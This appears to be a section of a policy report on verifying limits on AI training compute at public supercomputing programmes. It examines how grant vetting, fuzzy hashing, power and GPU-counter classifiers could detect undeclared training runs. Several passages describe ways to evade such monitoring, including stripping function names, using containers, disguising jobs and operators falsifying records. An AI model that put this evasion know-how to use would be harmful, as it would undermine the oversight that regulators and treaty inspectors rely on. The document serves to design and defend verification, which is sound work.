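INCITE publishes a fact sheet for each project with its title, investigators, scientific field, machine, node-hours and a summary of a few paragraphs. The first project in INCITE (2026) will simulate how metal ions bind to RNA and use the results to train a model called FeNNix-Bio, which could help in the search for new drugs. It received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora, enough for more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP at peak. The summary doesn't give the model's size or the share of the hours meant for training, so a reader cannot tell whether the training would use a thousandth of the ban's compute threshold or several times the threshold.

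Even the names in public records can be unreliable. OLCF's announcement credits this award to Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals, but the fact sheet lists Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University as principal investigator and doesn't mention Benali. The project may have changed its leader, which INCITE permits with approval. Declarations should be dated, with earlier versions kept, so that an inspector can see such a change.

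The full applications are confidential. INCITE promises not to release any part of them publicly without the principal investigator's permission, which protects unpublished ideas that a rival group could use. Future calls for proposals would have to state that inspectors may read some of what applicants submit.

The fact sheets could easily include two more public items: whether the project trains a model, and whether its planned FLOP fall below 10^22, between the MIRI draft's two thresholds or above both. Other scientists could then notice an implausible claim. Inspectors would confidentially receive the exact figures, the starting model and the fingerprint of the finished weights. Source code, unpublished data and company secrets could stay at the centre, where inspectors would read them without taking copies. The reviewers' names should stay secret even from inspectors, who need to know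 what a project will compute but don't need the panel's opinion of it.

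## Deciding who may use public AI computing programmes

Governments have set up programmes to supply researchers and companies with computing for AI, and several of them advertise their speed. A European start-up can get time on a public supercomputer within two working days, while an INCITE applicant waits about five months for a decision. An agreement on AI training could build on the checks these programmes already make, although officials designed them mainly to establish whether an applicant is eligible.

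### Four programmes and their rules

In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot matches researchers with computing time from federal agencies and companies, and has supported more than 800 projects. In September 2026 the foundation announced a centre to turn the pilot into a long-term service (MeriTalk, *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*). Dahan, who presented the pilot to researchers in 2026, recommends its small start-up projects to newcomers.

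At least two reviewers read each NAIRR proposal, which can be up to three pages long. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* promises a decision by the end of the month on requests received by the 15th, while NAIRR Pilot (2025) allows up to three months. Companies qualify only if they are start-ups or small businesses with federal grants, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Granted AI, a website that reproduces the call, lists short progress updates after one and six months and a three-page final report.

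The EU's AI Factories combine EuroHPC supercomputers with staff who help companies use them. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) covers the smallest grants, for which staff check only that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically sound. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval in four working days. Projects that need more go to a selection group after one of two monthly deadlines. According to EuroHPC JU (2025), companies can use up to 30 percent of EuroHPC's share of the machines, and winners of certain European innovation awards get time without further evaluation.

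The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) runs mainly on Isambard-AI in Bristol. The machine has 5,448 GH200 modules, the same type that Alps uses, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026). Newcomers can apply for 10,000 GPU-hours and small firms for 20,000. The largest awards, of up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, come from the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* describes a separate offer, also closed for now, of up to 1 million GPU-hours per start-up from a government investment fund.

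The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI. According to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the mission's platform is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, experiments, datasets and AI systems.

| | NAIRR pilot | EuroHPC AI Factories, industrial track | UK AI Research Resource | Genesis Mission platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
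| Eligible users | US-based researchers and educators; start-ups and small firms with federal grants | Companies based in the EU or an associated country | UK companies, universities, charities and public bodies | Partner institutions, including companies |
| Ways in | Start-up projects, research requests, classroom use, partnerships with companies | Playground, Fast Lane, Large Scale | Gateway, Rapid Access, larger calls, Sovereign AI | Funding awards and partnerships |
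| Speed | Up to 3 months | 2 to 4 working days; longer for Large Scale | Up to 2 months for small grants | About 4 months from funding call to first awards; immediate use of models after sign-on |
| Largest grant | Depends on the provider; can support training on hundreds of GPUs | Over 50,000 GPU-hours, for up to a year | 1.4 million GPU-hours | $60 million project over 3 years |
| Identity and nationality | Institutional email; US base | Location in an eligible country | Email code, background check, rules for certain nationalities | Login from the home institution |
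| Forbidden uses | Providers set their own rules | Access policy and individual calls set the conditions | Commercial or illegal use; anything outside the project description | None listed in the department's overview |
| Companies | Must discuss commercial inventions with the provider | Free for AI start-ups and small firms that innovate | Must fund part of the project | May join teams; some also supply computing |
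| Reports afterwards | Two updates and a final report | Final report | Research outcomes | None listed in the department's overview |

NAIRR and EuroHPC ask where an applicant is based, whereas the British rules also depend on nationality. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* say that special regulations apply to nationals of certain countries and that every user must comply with British and American export controls. Users guarantee that their answers in any background check are accurate. They may exchange data only with approved locations and may run only the project they described.

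The same terms forbid "any commercial use", which is hard to reconcile with the routes meant for companies, one of which supports AI products before launch. In April 2026 the government also gave Cosine, a London start-up, 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). Either these companies sign different terms, or the university doesn't count product development as commercial use.

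### Why start-ups get a quick answer

UKRI (2025), the UK's research funding agency, wants its Rapid Access route to let businesses "respond rapidly to market opportunities". One official reviews each application and checks whether the project is in scope, whether the computer time would add value and whether anyone has raised compliance concerns. EuroHPC says new users should be able to start without extensive procedures. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* presents the fund's speed as a way to cut red tape and keep up with the AI industry. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, argues that the United States must move quickly to compete with China (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

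These reasons are sensible. A young company may run out of money while a panel deliberates. Pelegrin (2026) describes peer review for EuroHPC's scientific users as taking one month for AI projects and six months for the largest simulations. Start-ups also change their plans often, so a company that had to declare its model, data and planned FLOP in detail might need to amend the declaration after every failed experiment. An official with two working days would struggle to check even the original declaration.

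However, a grant that is small for a supercomputing centre can be large by the MIRI draft's standards, so an inspector couldn't ignore a project just because it was approved quickly. On H100s at 40 percent efficiency, the UK's 10,000-hour grant for newcomers yields 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the draft's Monitored Threshold. A full Fast Lane grant yields 7 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest British award yields 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the level at which the draft would ban a training run.

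Part of the conflict is easy to remove. A company that can estimate its GPU-hours must already have some idea of its model's size and the amount of training data, and could write these down in minutes. The UK already requires businesses that use Rapid Access to state all their project costs and their subsidy history, because British law restricts state subsidies. If officials can collect that much information without giving up the fast route, they can also ask for a starting model and a token count.

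Checking the answers takes longer, but the company could begin work in the meantime. On a British route for grants of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, UKRI withheld the full award until a team had shown that its plans were feasible and would work at a larger scale. An agreement could likewise release 1,400 H100-hours immediately, about the level where the model clause's duty to declare begins, and the rest after an official had checked the declaration. A company spreading 20,000 hours evenly over three months would use up the first part in about six days.

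Protecting applicants' confidential plans could be harder than dealing with the extra paperwork. In the British call for large projects, applicants review each other's proposals, and UKRI rejects anyone who does not deliver the reviews on time. A start-up would not want other applicants to learn which model it plans to adapt or what data it has collected. NAIRR has a similar problem, because companies that supply computing sit on the committee that matches projects to machines. The NAIRR Pilot tells applicants to leave out proprietary information, and those who want only government machines can hide their proposals from the companies. A declaration would have to go to a separate official. The background information in the British call could be handled this way, because reviewers do not score it.

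Within three months of its launch, the Sovereign AI offer drew over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, including some to build frontier AI models, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million GPU-hours in a year, even if it ran without interruption. Officials have to turn many applicants away, but they select for the most promising companies, which would not tend to exclude the largest training runs.

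### The Genesis Mission in 2026

The Genesis Mission began with an executive order in November 2025. In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited teams to apply for $293 million, and on 22 July it announced 278 awards involving 342 institutions. Most went to small teams, though the largest project, on nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years. At the event where it announced the awards, the department also showed its platform in a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

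The platform's single sign-on lets researchers at laboratories, universities and companies use an account from their own institution. They can then choose an AI model through the Model Access Gateway, generate a key that lets their programs use it, and start work without arranging a purchase.

The shared login could help a verifier spot training runs split between centres. If every centre recorded the same identity for the same person, the verifier could add up that person's computer time much more easily. The login would not help if several colleagues each ran part of the work, so the records would also need a common project number.

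Companies soon became central to the Genesis Mission. In October, 11 of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Wilkinson (2026) also reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories in the teams chosen in July.

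These credits can move public research into commercial data centres. An inspector at Oak Ridge might see a project's simulations but miss the model that the same team trained in a company's cloud. Assuming $3 per H100-hour, a training run of 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent efficiency would cost $2.1 million, less than a thousandth of the companies' commitment. Genesis projects should therefore declare all their computing, whoever supplies it.

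Between July and the mission's first anniversary in November, its consortium of outside partners grew from about 40 organisations to around 70. By then, some 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Congress had not yet approved the 2027 budget, and both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office (FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Gil said that month that the mission had received over 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects (MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*). The mission also covers national security, and inspectors would need other methods for any classified work.

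Argonne National Laboratory had opened a related service in May. Researchers use it to send requests to language models running on the laboratory's own machines. The models include Argonne's AuroraGPT and others from Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) lists uses such as predicting when the hot plasma in a fusion experiment will become unstable and directing molecular simulations automatically.

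Such a service is easier to verify than ordinary access to a supercomputer. Users send inputs and receive outputs, while the laboratory decides what software runs on the accelerators. An inspector could check a single installation instead of hundreds of users' programs, and confirm that it never updates a model's parameters. The service would still run large language models on many accelerators around the clock, so an inspector who looked only for AI software would raise a false alarm. It could also produce text for training another model elsewhere, which would count toward the agreement's limits only when somebody trained on it.

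### A company that wants to adapt an open model

Suppose a small company wants to fine-tune a language model with 70 billion parameters that anyone can download. It has collected 50 billion tokens of engineering documents:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^9) = 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

At 40 percent efficiency, this run takes about 15,000 H100-hours. Its compute is twice the Monitored Threshold and about a fifth of the limit on further training of an existing model. Under the MIRI draft, the company would need approval and monitoring before starting the run.

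In Europe, the company could apply through the Fast Lane, stating the GPU-hours it needed. Staff would then assess the project's technical side. They might ask for the number of parameters to find out whether the program could run, because a model of this size does not fit on one accelerator during training. The answer would not trigger any extra check for a large model. If the company trained on 256 H100s at once, it would pass 10^22 FLOP after about 27 hours.

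In the UK, the applicant would use the Rapid Access route and again state its GPU-hours in advance. UKRI's three criteria do not include the model's size or origin. The university could ask about these later, because its terms require users to provide information about their data and software to verify compliance. On the larger routes, needing a lot of computing counts in an applicant's favour. Sovereign AI lists this need as one of four criteria, and the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) also looked for earlier use of GPUs in frontier AI research.

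NAIRR would accept the company only if it held a federal grant. The company would have to justify the computing it wanted in a three-page proposal, and reviewers could reduce the amount before awarding it. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) recommends the programme for training jobs that need hundreds of GPUs, so this request would not stand out. A reviewer might well ask which model the company planned to use, but only to judge the proposal. The progress update after one month could come too late, since 256 H100s would finish the run in less than three days.

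The company could use a finished model through Genesis as soon as it signed on as a partner. To retrain one, it would need computing time, which it could get, for example, as a member of a team that won an award. Reviewers would then see its plans during the funding competition, months before the training began. The department's overview of the mission mentions no limit on model size.

All these programmes collect some information about computing needs before they grant time, but none of their published criteria sets a FLOP threshold above which an official must look more closely. They also don't routinely add up grants from different countries. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list the UK among the countries whose applicants may use some of its machines. A British company with a full Fast Lane grant and a Rapid Access grant would have 70,000 GPU-hours. If both machines had H100s running at 40 percent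 efficiency, that would be enough to reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit on further training of an existing model.

### From the applicant to the job

Vetting can establish who is responsible for a project. A verified email address proves little by itself, but together with company records and a background check it links the account to a real organisation. Less is known about the project's other users. On Isambard-AI, a project leader may create further accounts for colleagues at institutions named on the grant, and is responsible for what they do. With a federated login, the laboratory relies on the home institution to verify who its staff are.

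An application also records what the user claims to be doing. This is useful even if the claim is false, because anyone who runs something else on Isambard-AI has broken a contract, and the university can stop the program or close the account without proving a motive. The university can pass project details to British authorities, but the terms do not mention foreign inspectors. It could add them fairly easily by publishing a new version of the terms.

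Background checks and contracts don't show what the machine computed. Genesis has the same gap despite its attention to security. Early in 2026, Gil described teams that test the platform with simulated AI attacks (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). Such tests can expose weaknesses an intruder might use, but a researcher with a valid account can train an undeclared model without breaking in.

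In April 2026 the government was asked in Parliament what monitoring and audits would stop people from using the UK's supercomputers to train AI in breach of copyright. In her reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Lloyd of Effra (2026) cited binding contracts, and investigations where there is evidence or reasonable suspicion of a breach. She did not mention routine audits. If someone disguised a training run as a simulation, that evidence would have to come from the computing centre's job records.

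## Identifying programs from a computing centre's own records

A supercomputer's scheduler records who ran a job, when, and on which nodes, but rarely what the program did. Computing centres have worked for years on ways to find out, because some users abuse their machines. In 2014, for example, researchers used a National Science Foundation supercomputer to mine digital currency (Copos and Peisert, *Catch Me If You Can*, 2020).

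Centres have tried to recognise a program by comparing its file with known files, or by comparing its use of processors, memory and power with that of earlier runs. An inspector could use either method to check whether a job declared as a climate simulation was one.

### Why names are weak evidence

Users choose the names of their jobs and most of their program files, so anyone hiding a training run can call it a climate simulation. Even when users aren't hiding anything, the names often don't help identify the program. Many compilers name their output "a.out" unless the user picks another name. For a Python program, the log shows only "python", the name of the software that runs the script, whether the script draws a chart or trains a language model.

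Centres can also log which pre-installed software packages, called modules, a job loads. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) explains why these logs are unreliable. Some modules load by default or because another module depends on them, and users copy old job scripts without removing modules they no longer need. A program that users compile themselves may not need a module.

### Comparing program files

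A centre can identify a file by its *hash*, a short string calculated from the contents. An ordinary hash changes completely if one character of the file changes, so it can find only exact copies. That works for the many researchers who run the same program repeatedly on new data, until they fix a bug or switch compilers.

*Fuzzy hashing*, a technique from malware detection, gives similar files similar hashes. The tool SSDeep cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on the contents, so an insertion near the beginning doesn't move every later cut. It calculates a short code for each piece and joins the codes into one hash. To compare two hashes, it counts the character insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps needed to turn one into the other, then converts the count into a score from 0 for no similarity to 100 for practically identical files.

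Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, tried to identify which software package a program file belonged to, using 5,333 files from 92 packages at the University of Basel. They hashed the raw file, the readable text inside it and the names of its functions. Two versions of the malaria simulator OpenMalaria had a similarity score of 79 when compared by function names. They then trained a *random forest*, a set of decision trees that vote on an answer, to assign files to packages. Function names were by far the most useful evidence, because programmers seldom rename functions between versions.

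To see how the method handles new software, Jakobsche and Ciorba left 19 packages out of the training data. The classifier was supposed to label their files "unknown". Its *precision*, the share of these labels that were correct, was 92 percent. Its *recall*, the share of unknown files that it caught, was 75 percent. A common summary combines the two:

F-score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

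The classifier scored 0.83 on the unknown files, against an average of 0.90 over all categories. The lower figure matters more to a verifier. The classifier mistook about 213 of the 852 unknown files for familiar packages and flagged about 56 of the 1,793 familiar files as unknown. A stricter setting would catch more unknown programs but raise more false alarms. The test was easier than real use, because staff had installed and labelled all the software and none of it was malicious.

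SIREN applied the method to users' own jobs on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. It loads a small piece of software into each program at startup to record the program's libraries, compilers and fuzzy hashes and send them to a database. Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs with it between December 2024 and March 2025. One volunteer ran 88 percent of these jobs, all using only standard system commands, so the trial covered far less scientific software than the total suggests.

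One volunteer had run a program whose file and folder names did not identify it. Its hashes matched those of ICON, a weather and climate model, with a score of 100 in every category, so somebody had also run practically the same file under a clear name. Six other matches with ICON scored 0 on the raw file but 82 on function names. The program's libraries included several that climate codes commonly use, which is also consistent with ICON.

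This is good evidence that the method can identify a program despite a meaningless name. However, Jakobsche and colleagues had taken the label "ICON" from file and folder names. If a group consistently called its training program ICON, the database would store the false label, and the method would apply it to similar files.

### Python, containers and new code

File comparison works best on the compiled programs that scientists have used for decades and worst on AI training software. A typical training run starts Python, which loads PyTorch and follows a script, so comparing the executable identifies only Python. SIREN partly solves this problem by recording which Python packages a job loads and by hashing the script. A verifier would learn that the job used PyTorch but not how large the model was, because the same script can train a model with 100 million parameters or 70 billion, depending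 on a settings file. GPU-hours would still be the best guide to the size of the run.

Many AI users also run their software in *containers*, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. SIREN did not collect data inside containers, because its own software was missing there. It also missed programs that carry all their libraries inside a single file. Jakobsche and colleagues planned to add support for containers, which seems feasible for a centre that controls how containers start.

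A user can easily hide which program they are running. Standard tools can remove the function names from a compiled program, and the Basel classifier does not work without those names. SIREN records only the first process of a parallel job, to avoid thousands of duplicates, so a user could start a climate code as the first process and a training program as all the others.

New code is hard to identify even when users are honest. The Basel classifier can at best label it unknown, and researchers write new code all the time. One volunteer on LUMI ran 175 different ICON files in three months. Those files resembled one another, but a doctoral student's first simulation program may resemble nothing in the database.

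### Recognising programs by how they use the machine

A centre can examine how a program uses the hardware instead of examining its file. A weather model and a chemistry code have different patterns of calculation, memory use and network traffic, and these patterns persist when the user renames or recompiles the program.

Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) describe the best-known early system in *Taxonomist*. Their machine at Sandia National Laboratories had 52 nodes and no accelerators, and recorded 721 measurements per node every second. For each measurement they calculated 11 statistics, such as the average and the spread, and trained a classifier on 11 benchmark programs that imitate scientific codes. If the classifier was less than 75 percent confident, it labelled the job unknown.

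Taxonomist identified the benchmarks almost perfectly when its training data included every program with every input, a condition Ates and colleagues call unrealistic. It also did well when they withheld one input or one program, although it confused two solvers that behave alike. They then tested it on cryptocurrency miners, a password cracker and 58,366 jobs that 28 users had run over six months. Its F-scores were again nearly perfect, but the only correct answer in these tests was "unknown", so the miners and the ordinary research jobs got the same label. Staff would have had to train it on the programs their users normally run before it could pick out the miners.

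Li, Cook and Chen used real programs in *Detecting and Identifying Applications by Job Signatures in HPC Systems* (2021). They reduced each of more than 18,000 jobs from NERSC's former machine Cori to statistics on power, memory use and instructions per processor cycle. Their classifier recognised the weather model WRF best and the chemistry package NWChem worst, and they concede that it performed poorly on some programs. They took the correct labels from users' job scripts, so this method also depended on users naming their programs honestly.

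Copos and Peisert needed only one sensor, which measured the electric current of a whole 36-node rack 120 times per second. They did the work between 2015 and 2017, again on processors without accelerators. Their abstract reports precision of up to 97 percent and recall of 95 percent for particular programs, but the full results are much more uneven. With one program running at a time, three of the ten benchmarks scored a perfect 1.0. Another, CG, scored 0.06 because the classifier recognised only 3 percent of its samples.

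Production racks usually run several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert simulated this by adding recorded power curves together, and the classifier's average accuracy fell as they added more. The most power-hungry programs remained recognisable, and the classifier still identified one of them among ten others with precision and recall of about 93 percent. This is encouraging for a verifier, since a large training run uses a lot of power. But the classifier could identify only programs in its training data, and Copos and Peisert did not consider users who try to avoid detection.

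In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, an early public test on accelerators, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released measurements from 3,430 deep-learning jobs and asked researchers to identify which of 26 neural-network designs each job was training. Each sample covered about a minute of seven GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use. The best initial classifier was right 93 percent of the time on samples from the middle of a job. The best result on samples from the first minute was 83 percent, perhaps because every job begins by loading data.

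Every labelled job trained a neural network, so the challenge tested whether a classifier can tell one kind of AI from another, not whether it can tell AI from simulation. The 26 designs included BERT, an early language model, and SchNet, which predicts the properties of molecules. A classifier that reliably told such models apart could help check whether a project that declared a molecular model was training a language model instead. The four molecular and other graph networks made up only 4 percent of the labelled jobs, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a classifier can make this distinction.

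Comparing files and comparing patterns of resource use have opposite weaknesses. Ates and colleagues object that the same source code can produce very different files under different compilers. Jakobsche and Ciorba reply that a program's resource use changes with its input and with other activity on the machine. Both objections are fair, but a centre could use the two methods together. A renamed or recompiled program would then match a known program in one record but not in the other.

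### Newer work and a month on Perlmutter

These classifiers learned from data recorded on the MIT cluster's V100 accelerators, which are now old. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) still uses the cluster's recordings from 2021 to predict electricity demand, and reports that jobs longer than a day took 70 percent of its GPU-hours. A centre with a similar mix of jobs could cover most of its computing by examining only those longer than a day.

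Other recent studies use similar measurements for different purposes. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups 18 GPU programs, including simulations, AI and mixtures of the two, by how they draw power and respond to limits on it. It predicts a new program's power use from a short test, with an average error of 4 percent. But a simulation and a training run that draw power in the same way could end up in the same group. *INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026) combines readings from nodes, schedulers and power equipment to find faults and wasted energy, but a forbidden training job that is well run would show neither.

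Perlmutter, a large supercomputer, already records detailed GPU activity without any treaty requiring it. Its monitoring system reads each GPU's counters every 10 seconds, and users cannot change this rate. The counters measure the activity of different calculating units, memory traffic, data exchanged with other GPUs, energy and temperature. Cankur and colleagues matched these readings to jobs by node and time, producing data that a classifier could use.

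They found that 81 percent of jobs were *memory-bound*, which means that the speed of moving data limited them more than the speed of calculation. The test divides one rate by the other:

arithmetic intensity = operations per second ÷ bytes moved per second

Adding two 64-bit numbers from memory and storing the result takes one operation and moves 24 bytes, or about 0.04 operations per byte. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory needs about 6 operations per byte before calculation becomes the bottleneck. Simulations that update millions of cells with a few operations each tend to fall below that level, whereas training a large language model often exceeds it because it mostly multiplies large blocks of numbers.

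The 81 percent of jobs classified as memory-bound could still include AI training. That figure counts only 64-bit operations, and training a language model with 16-bit numbers involves almost none, so this test would classify such training as memory-bound. Cankur and colleagues found similar proportions for other number formats, but even with the right format, about a fifth of the jobs, or 15,000 in the month, were limited by calculation. They also classified each job by the majority of its readings, so a job that trained a model for two-fifths of its running time could still count as memory-bound.

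How steadily a job uses its GPUs may be a better clue. Twelve percent of four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs, and the typical job on more than 512 GPUs had a program running on them only about 20 percent of the time. An efficient training run keeps its GPUs busy almost continuously, so one that lasted for days on that many would stand out. Some well-tuned simulations would stand out too, and staff would have to tell the two apart.

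An inspector would need to include the staff jobs that Cankur and colleagues left out, because a centre that cooperated in a secret training run could use a staff account. Cankur and colleagues also did not try to identify programs, since the counters don't record which functions a program calls.

### Checking a job against its declaration

Under an agreement on AI, a verifier often only needs to check whether a job matches the program named in its declaration. Jakobsche and Ciorba suggest comparing each program with what the user normally runs and with the purpose of the project's allocation. A sudden change could mean that the project has changed direction or that somebody has stolen a password.

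The centre could collect a baseline for this comparison before the project begins, when many INCITE applicants already test their programs on the machine. An inspector could watch a short run of the declared code and save its hashes and pattern of resource use. Researchers would submit a new version whenever they changed the code, and most updates would have a high enough similarity score to be approved without questions.

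The group in the invented battery project declared 590,000 node-hours for a quantum chemistry code. The table shows what might appear in the records if it used those hours to run something else.

| Program the group runs | Job name | File comparison | Resource pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared code, newly compiled | Fits | Similar to the saved version | Probably fits |
| Another chemistry code | Can be made to fit | Probably unknown | May fit if the codes behave alike |
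| Language model training in Python | Can be made to fit | Shows PyTorch if the centre records packages | Probably departs from the saved pattern |
| The same training in a container | Can be made to fit | Nothing from a system like SIREN | Probably departs from the saved pattern |

Of these records, only the resource pattern would be likely to expose both training runs. A departure from the declared pattern is only a reason to ask questions, because the chemistry code might behave differently on larger structures. A group could also build its training program to imitate the declared pattern, though the program would run somewhat slower. None of these studies tested such imitation.

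A centre could start by identifying its most popular programs. Copos and Peisert cite earlier studies in which 10 to 50 programs made up 60 to 80 percent of the workload. That would leave at least 20 percent unidentified. On Perlmutter, 20 percent of a year's computing, at 40 percent efficiency, is enough for five training runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

### Records that the operator controls

A centre that wants to catch misuse by its own users can rely on these methods fairly well. Users cannot edit the scheduler's log or the counter readings, and most people who misuse a machine will not know exactly what the staff can see. A foreign government that suspects the centre itself can rely on the methods less, because the centre keeps the records.

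Staff could switch off monitoring on certain nodes, replace a job's readings with those from an old simulation, or train the classifier to label an AI training program as a climate code. With SIREN, they wouldn't have to tamper with the data. To reduce overhead, SIREN doesn't compute fuzzy hashes of programs in system folders, where only administrators can install software. If staff put an AI training program there, SIREN would record its libraries but not its hash.

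Newer hardware has the same problem. On-chip readings can reliably detect language model training when the operator is honest, but *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the operator controls the software that reads them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that current GPUs offer few measurements an outsider can trust.

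Inspectors could make the records harder to falsify by receiving copies as the machine produces them. Staff could then no longer rewrite a job's records after someone asked about it. To falsify them, they would have to invent consistent hashes, counter readings and power figures while the job was running. Fuzzy hashes suit this arrangement because a centre can share them without handing over the programs. An inspector could also install a meter on a rack's power supply, as Copos and Peisert did, and read it without using the centre's software. But to recognise a program from that meter, the inspector would still need sample runs, and would have to check that the centre had run the program it claimed.

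## Checking numerical precision

Simulations traditionally calculate with 64-bit numbers, while developers train language models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit ones. An accelerator has separate circuits for different number formats and counts how often each is busy, so an inspector could look up which formats a job used. This is useful evidence on the chips in the Perlmutter supercomputer, but it is weaker on newer chips, because manufacturers have cut back the 64-bit circuits and scientists can now get 64-bit accuracy from the circuits built for AI.

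### Number formats

A computer stores a number with a fractional part much as scientific notation does, using a sign, some significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The number in a format's name is its total length in bits. The table lists the common formats.

| Format | Significant bits | Decimal digits, roughly | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 16 | Simulation |
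| FP32 | 24 | 7 | Some simulation; small scientific models |
| FP16 | 11 | 3 | AI training |
| BF16 (16 bits, with the range of FP32) | 8 | 2 | AI training |
| FP8 | 3 or 4 | 1 | AI training and inference |
| FP4 | 2 | Less than 1 | Mostly inference |

FP4 can represent only 15 values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Chips also support INT8, which stores whole numbers from −128 to 127.

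Long simulations need many digits because they add small changes to large numbers. Suppose a climate model has soil at 288 kelvin that warms by 0.00001 kelvin in each time step. Near 288, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.00003 apart. The program rounds each sum to the nearest one, which is 288 again, so the soil never warms. In FP64 the gap is about 6 × 10^-14, so the program keeps the change. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026), a review by 40 specialists, describes FP64 as a safety margin that usually spares programmers from worrying about rounding.

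Training tolerates much coarser numbers. Each step estimates how the parameters should change from a small sample of the data, so the estimate is already noisy, and later steps can correct earlier errors. Tiny changes could still be lost to rounding, as in the soil example, so training programs usually keep a master copy of the parameters in FP32 and use a shorter format only for the multiplications. This tolerance has limits, as the Apertus team found when it tried 8-bit numbers and went back to 16-bit. But developers keep trying shorter formats. Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026), in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores*, report that FP4 is spreading from inference to training.

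### What the counters show

Besides its ordinary calculating units, an accelerator has *matrix units*, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. NVIDIA calls them Tensor Cores. Neural networks consist largely of such multiplications, so matrix units do most of the work in training. Perlmutter's monitoring system records the share of clock cycles in which each kind of unit is active. A textbook simulation and a textbook training run should look like this:

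| Counter | Simulation | Language model training |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 units | Active throughout | Near zero |
| FP32 units (the counter includes whole-number arithmetic) | Low | Moderate |
| FP16 units | Near zero | Low |
| Matrix units | Near zero | High and steady |

Many real jobs don't fit the textbook patterns for simulation or training. In the month of Perlmutter data that Cankur and colleagues studied, 44 percent of jobs used only the FP64 units, as a textbook simulation would. About 9 percent used the matrix units either alone or with the FP32 units, which is closest to the pattern for training. Jobs that combined matrix and FP32 units had the steadiest activity, with a median of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means constant, compared with 0.60 for the FP64-only jobs.

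Another 18 percent of jobs used both matrix and FP64 units. The A100's matrix units can multiply FP64 numbers as well as lower-precision ones, and Perlmutter records one figure for all formats. A chemistry code that multiplies large FP64 matrices therefore raises the same counter as a language model does. Inspectors would need separate counts for each format to tell the two workloads apart.

Even so, the counters can rule out a large training run more often than GPU-hours alone. Cankur and colleagues estimate a job's speed by multiplying each unit's activity by its peak speed. A verifier could use the same method to lower the ceiling on a project's computation:

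ceiling = GPU-hours × 3,600 × sum of (activity × peak speed) over all units

A project with a million A100-hours could have performed up to 1.1 × 10^24 operations at the chip's 16-bit peak, just above the Strict Threshold, where the MIRI draft's ban begins. If the matrix units were active 2 percent of the time and the FP64 units 30 percent, with little activity elsewhere, the ceiling would fall to 3.3 × 10^22, based on NVIDIA's ratings of 312 TFLOP/s for the matrix units and 9.7 for the FP64 units. The project could still have trained a model above the Monitored Threshold, but not one near the Strict Threshold.

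### Simulation in short formats, training in long ones

Many scientists no longer use FP64 for everything. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts moved its main forecasts to FP32 in 2021 and used some of the time it saved to add vertical layers to its ensemble forecasts. Molecular simulation programs such as GROMACS do most of their arithmetic in FP32. Physicists who simulate quarks often solve their equations roughly with 16-bit numbers, calculate the remaining error in FP64, and solve for a correction, repeating the process until the error is small enough. Agullo and colleagues expect more work of this kind, in which a program finds candidate answers quickly and checks them at higher precision.

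Such a program may show little FP64 activity even though it trains nothing. FP64 activity also doesn't prove that a job trained no model. PyTorch uses FP32 by default, and models that predict the forces between atoms often need even more precision because they depend on small differences in energy. DeePMD-kit, a popular program for training such models, uses FP64 by default.

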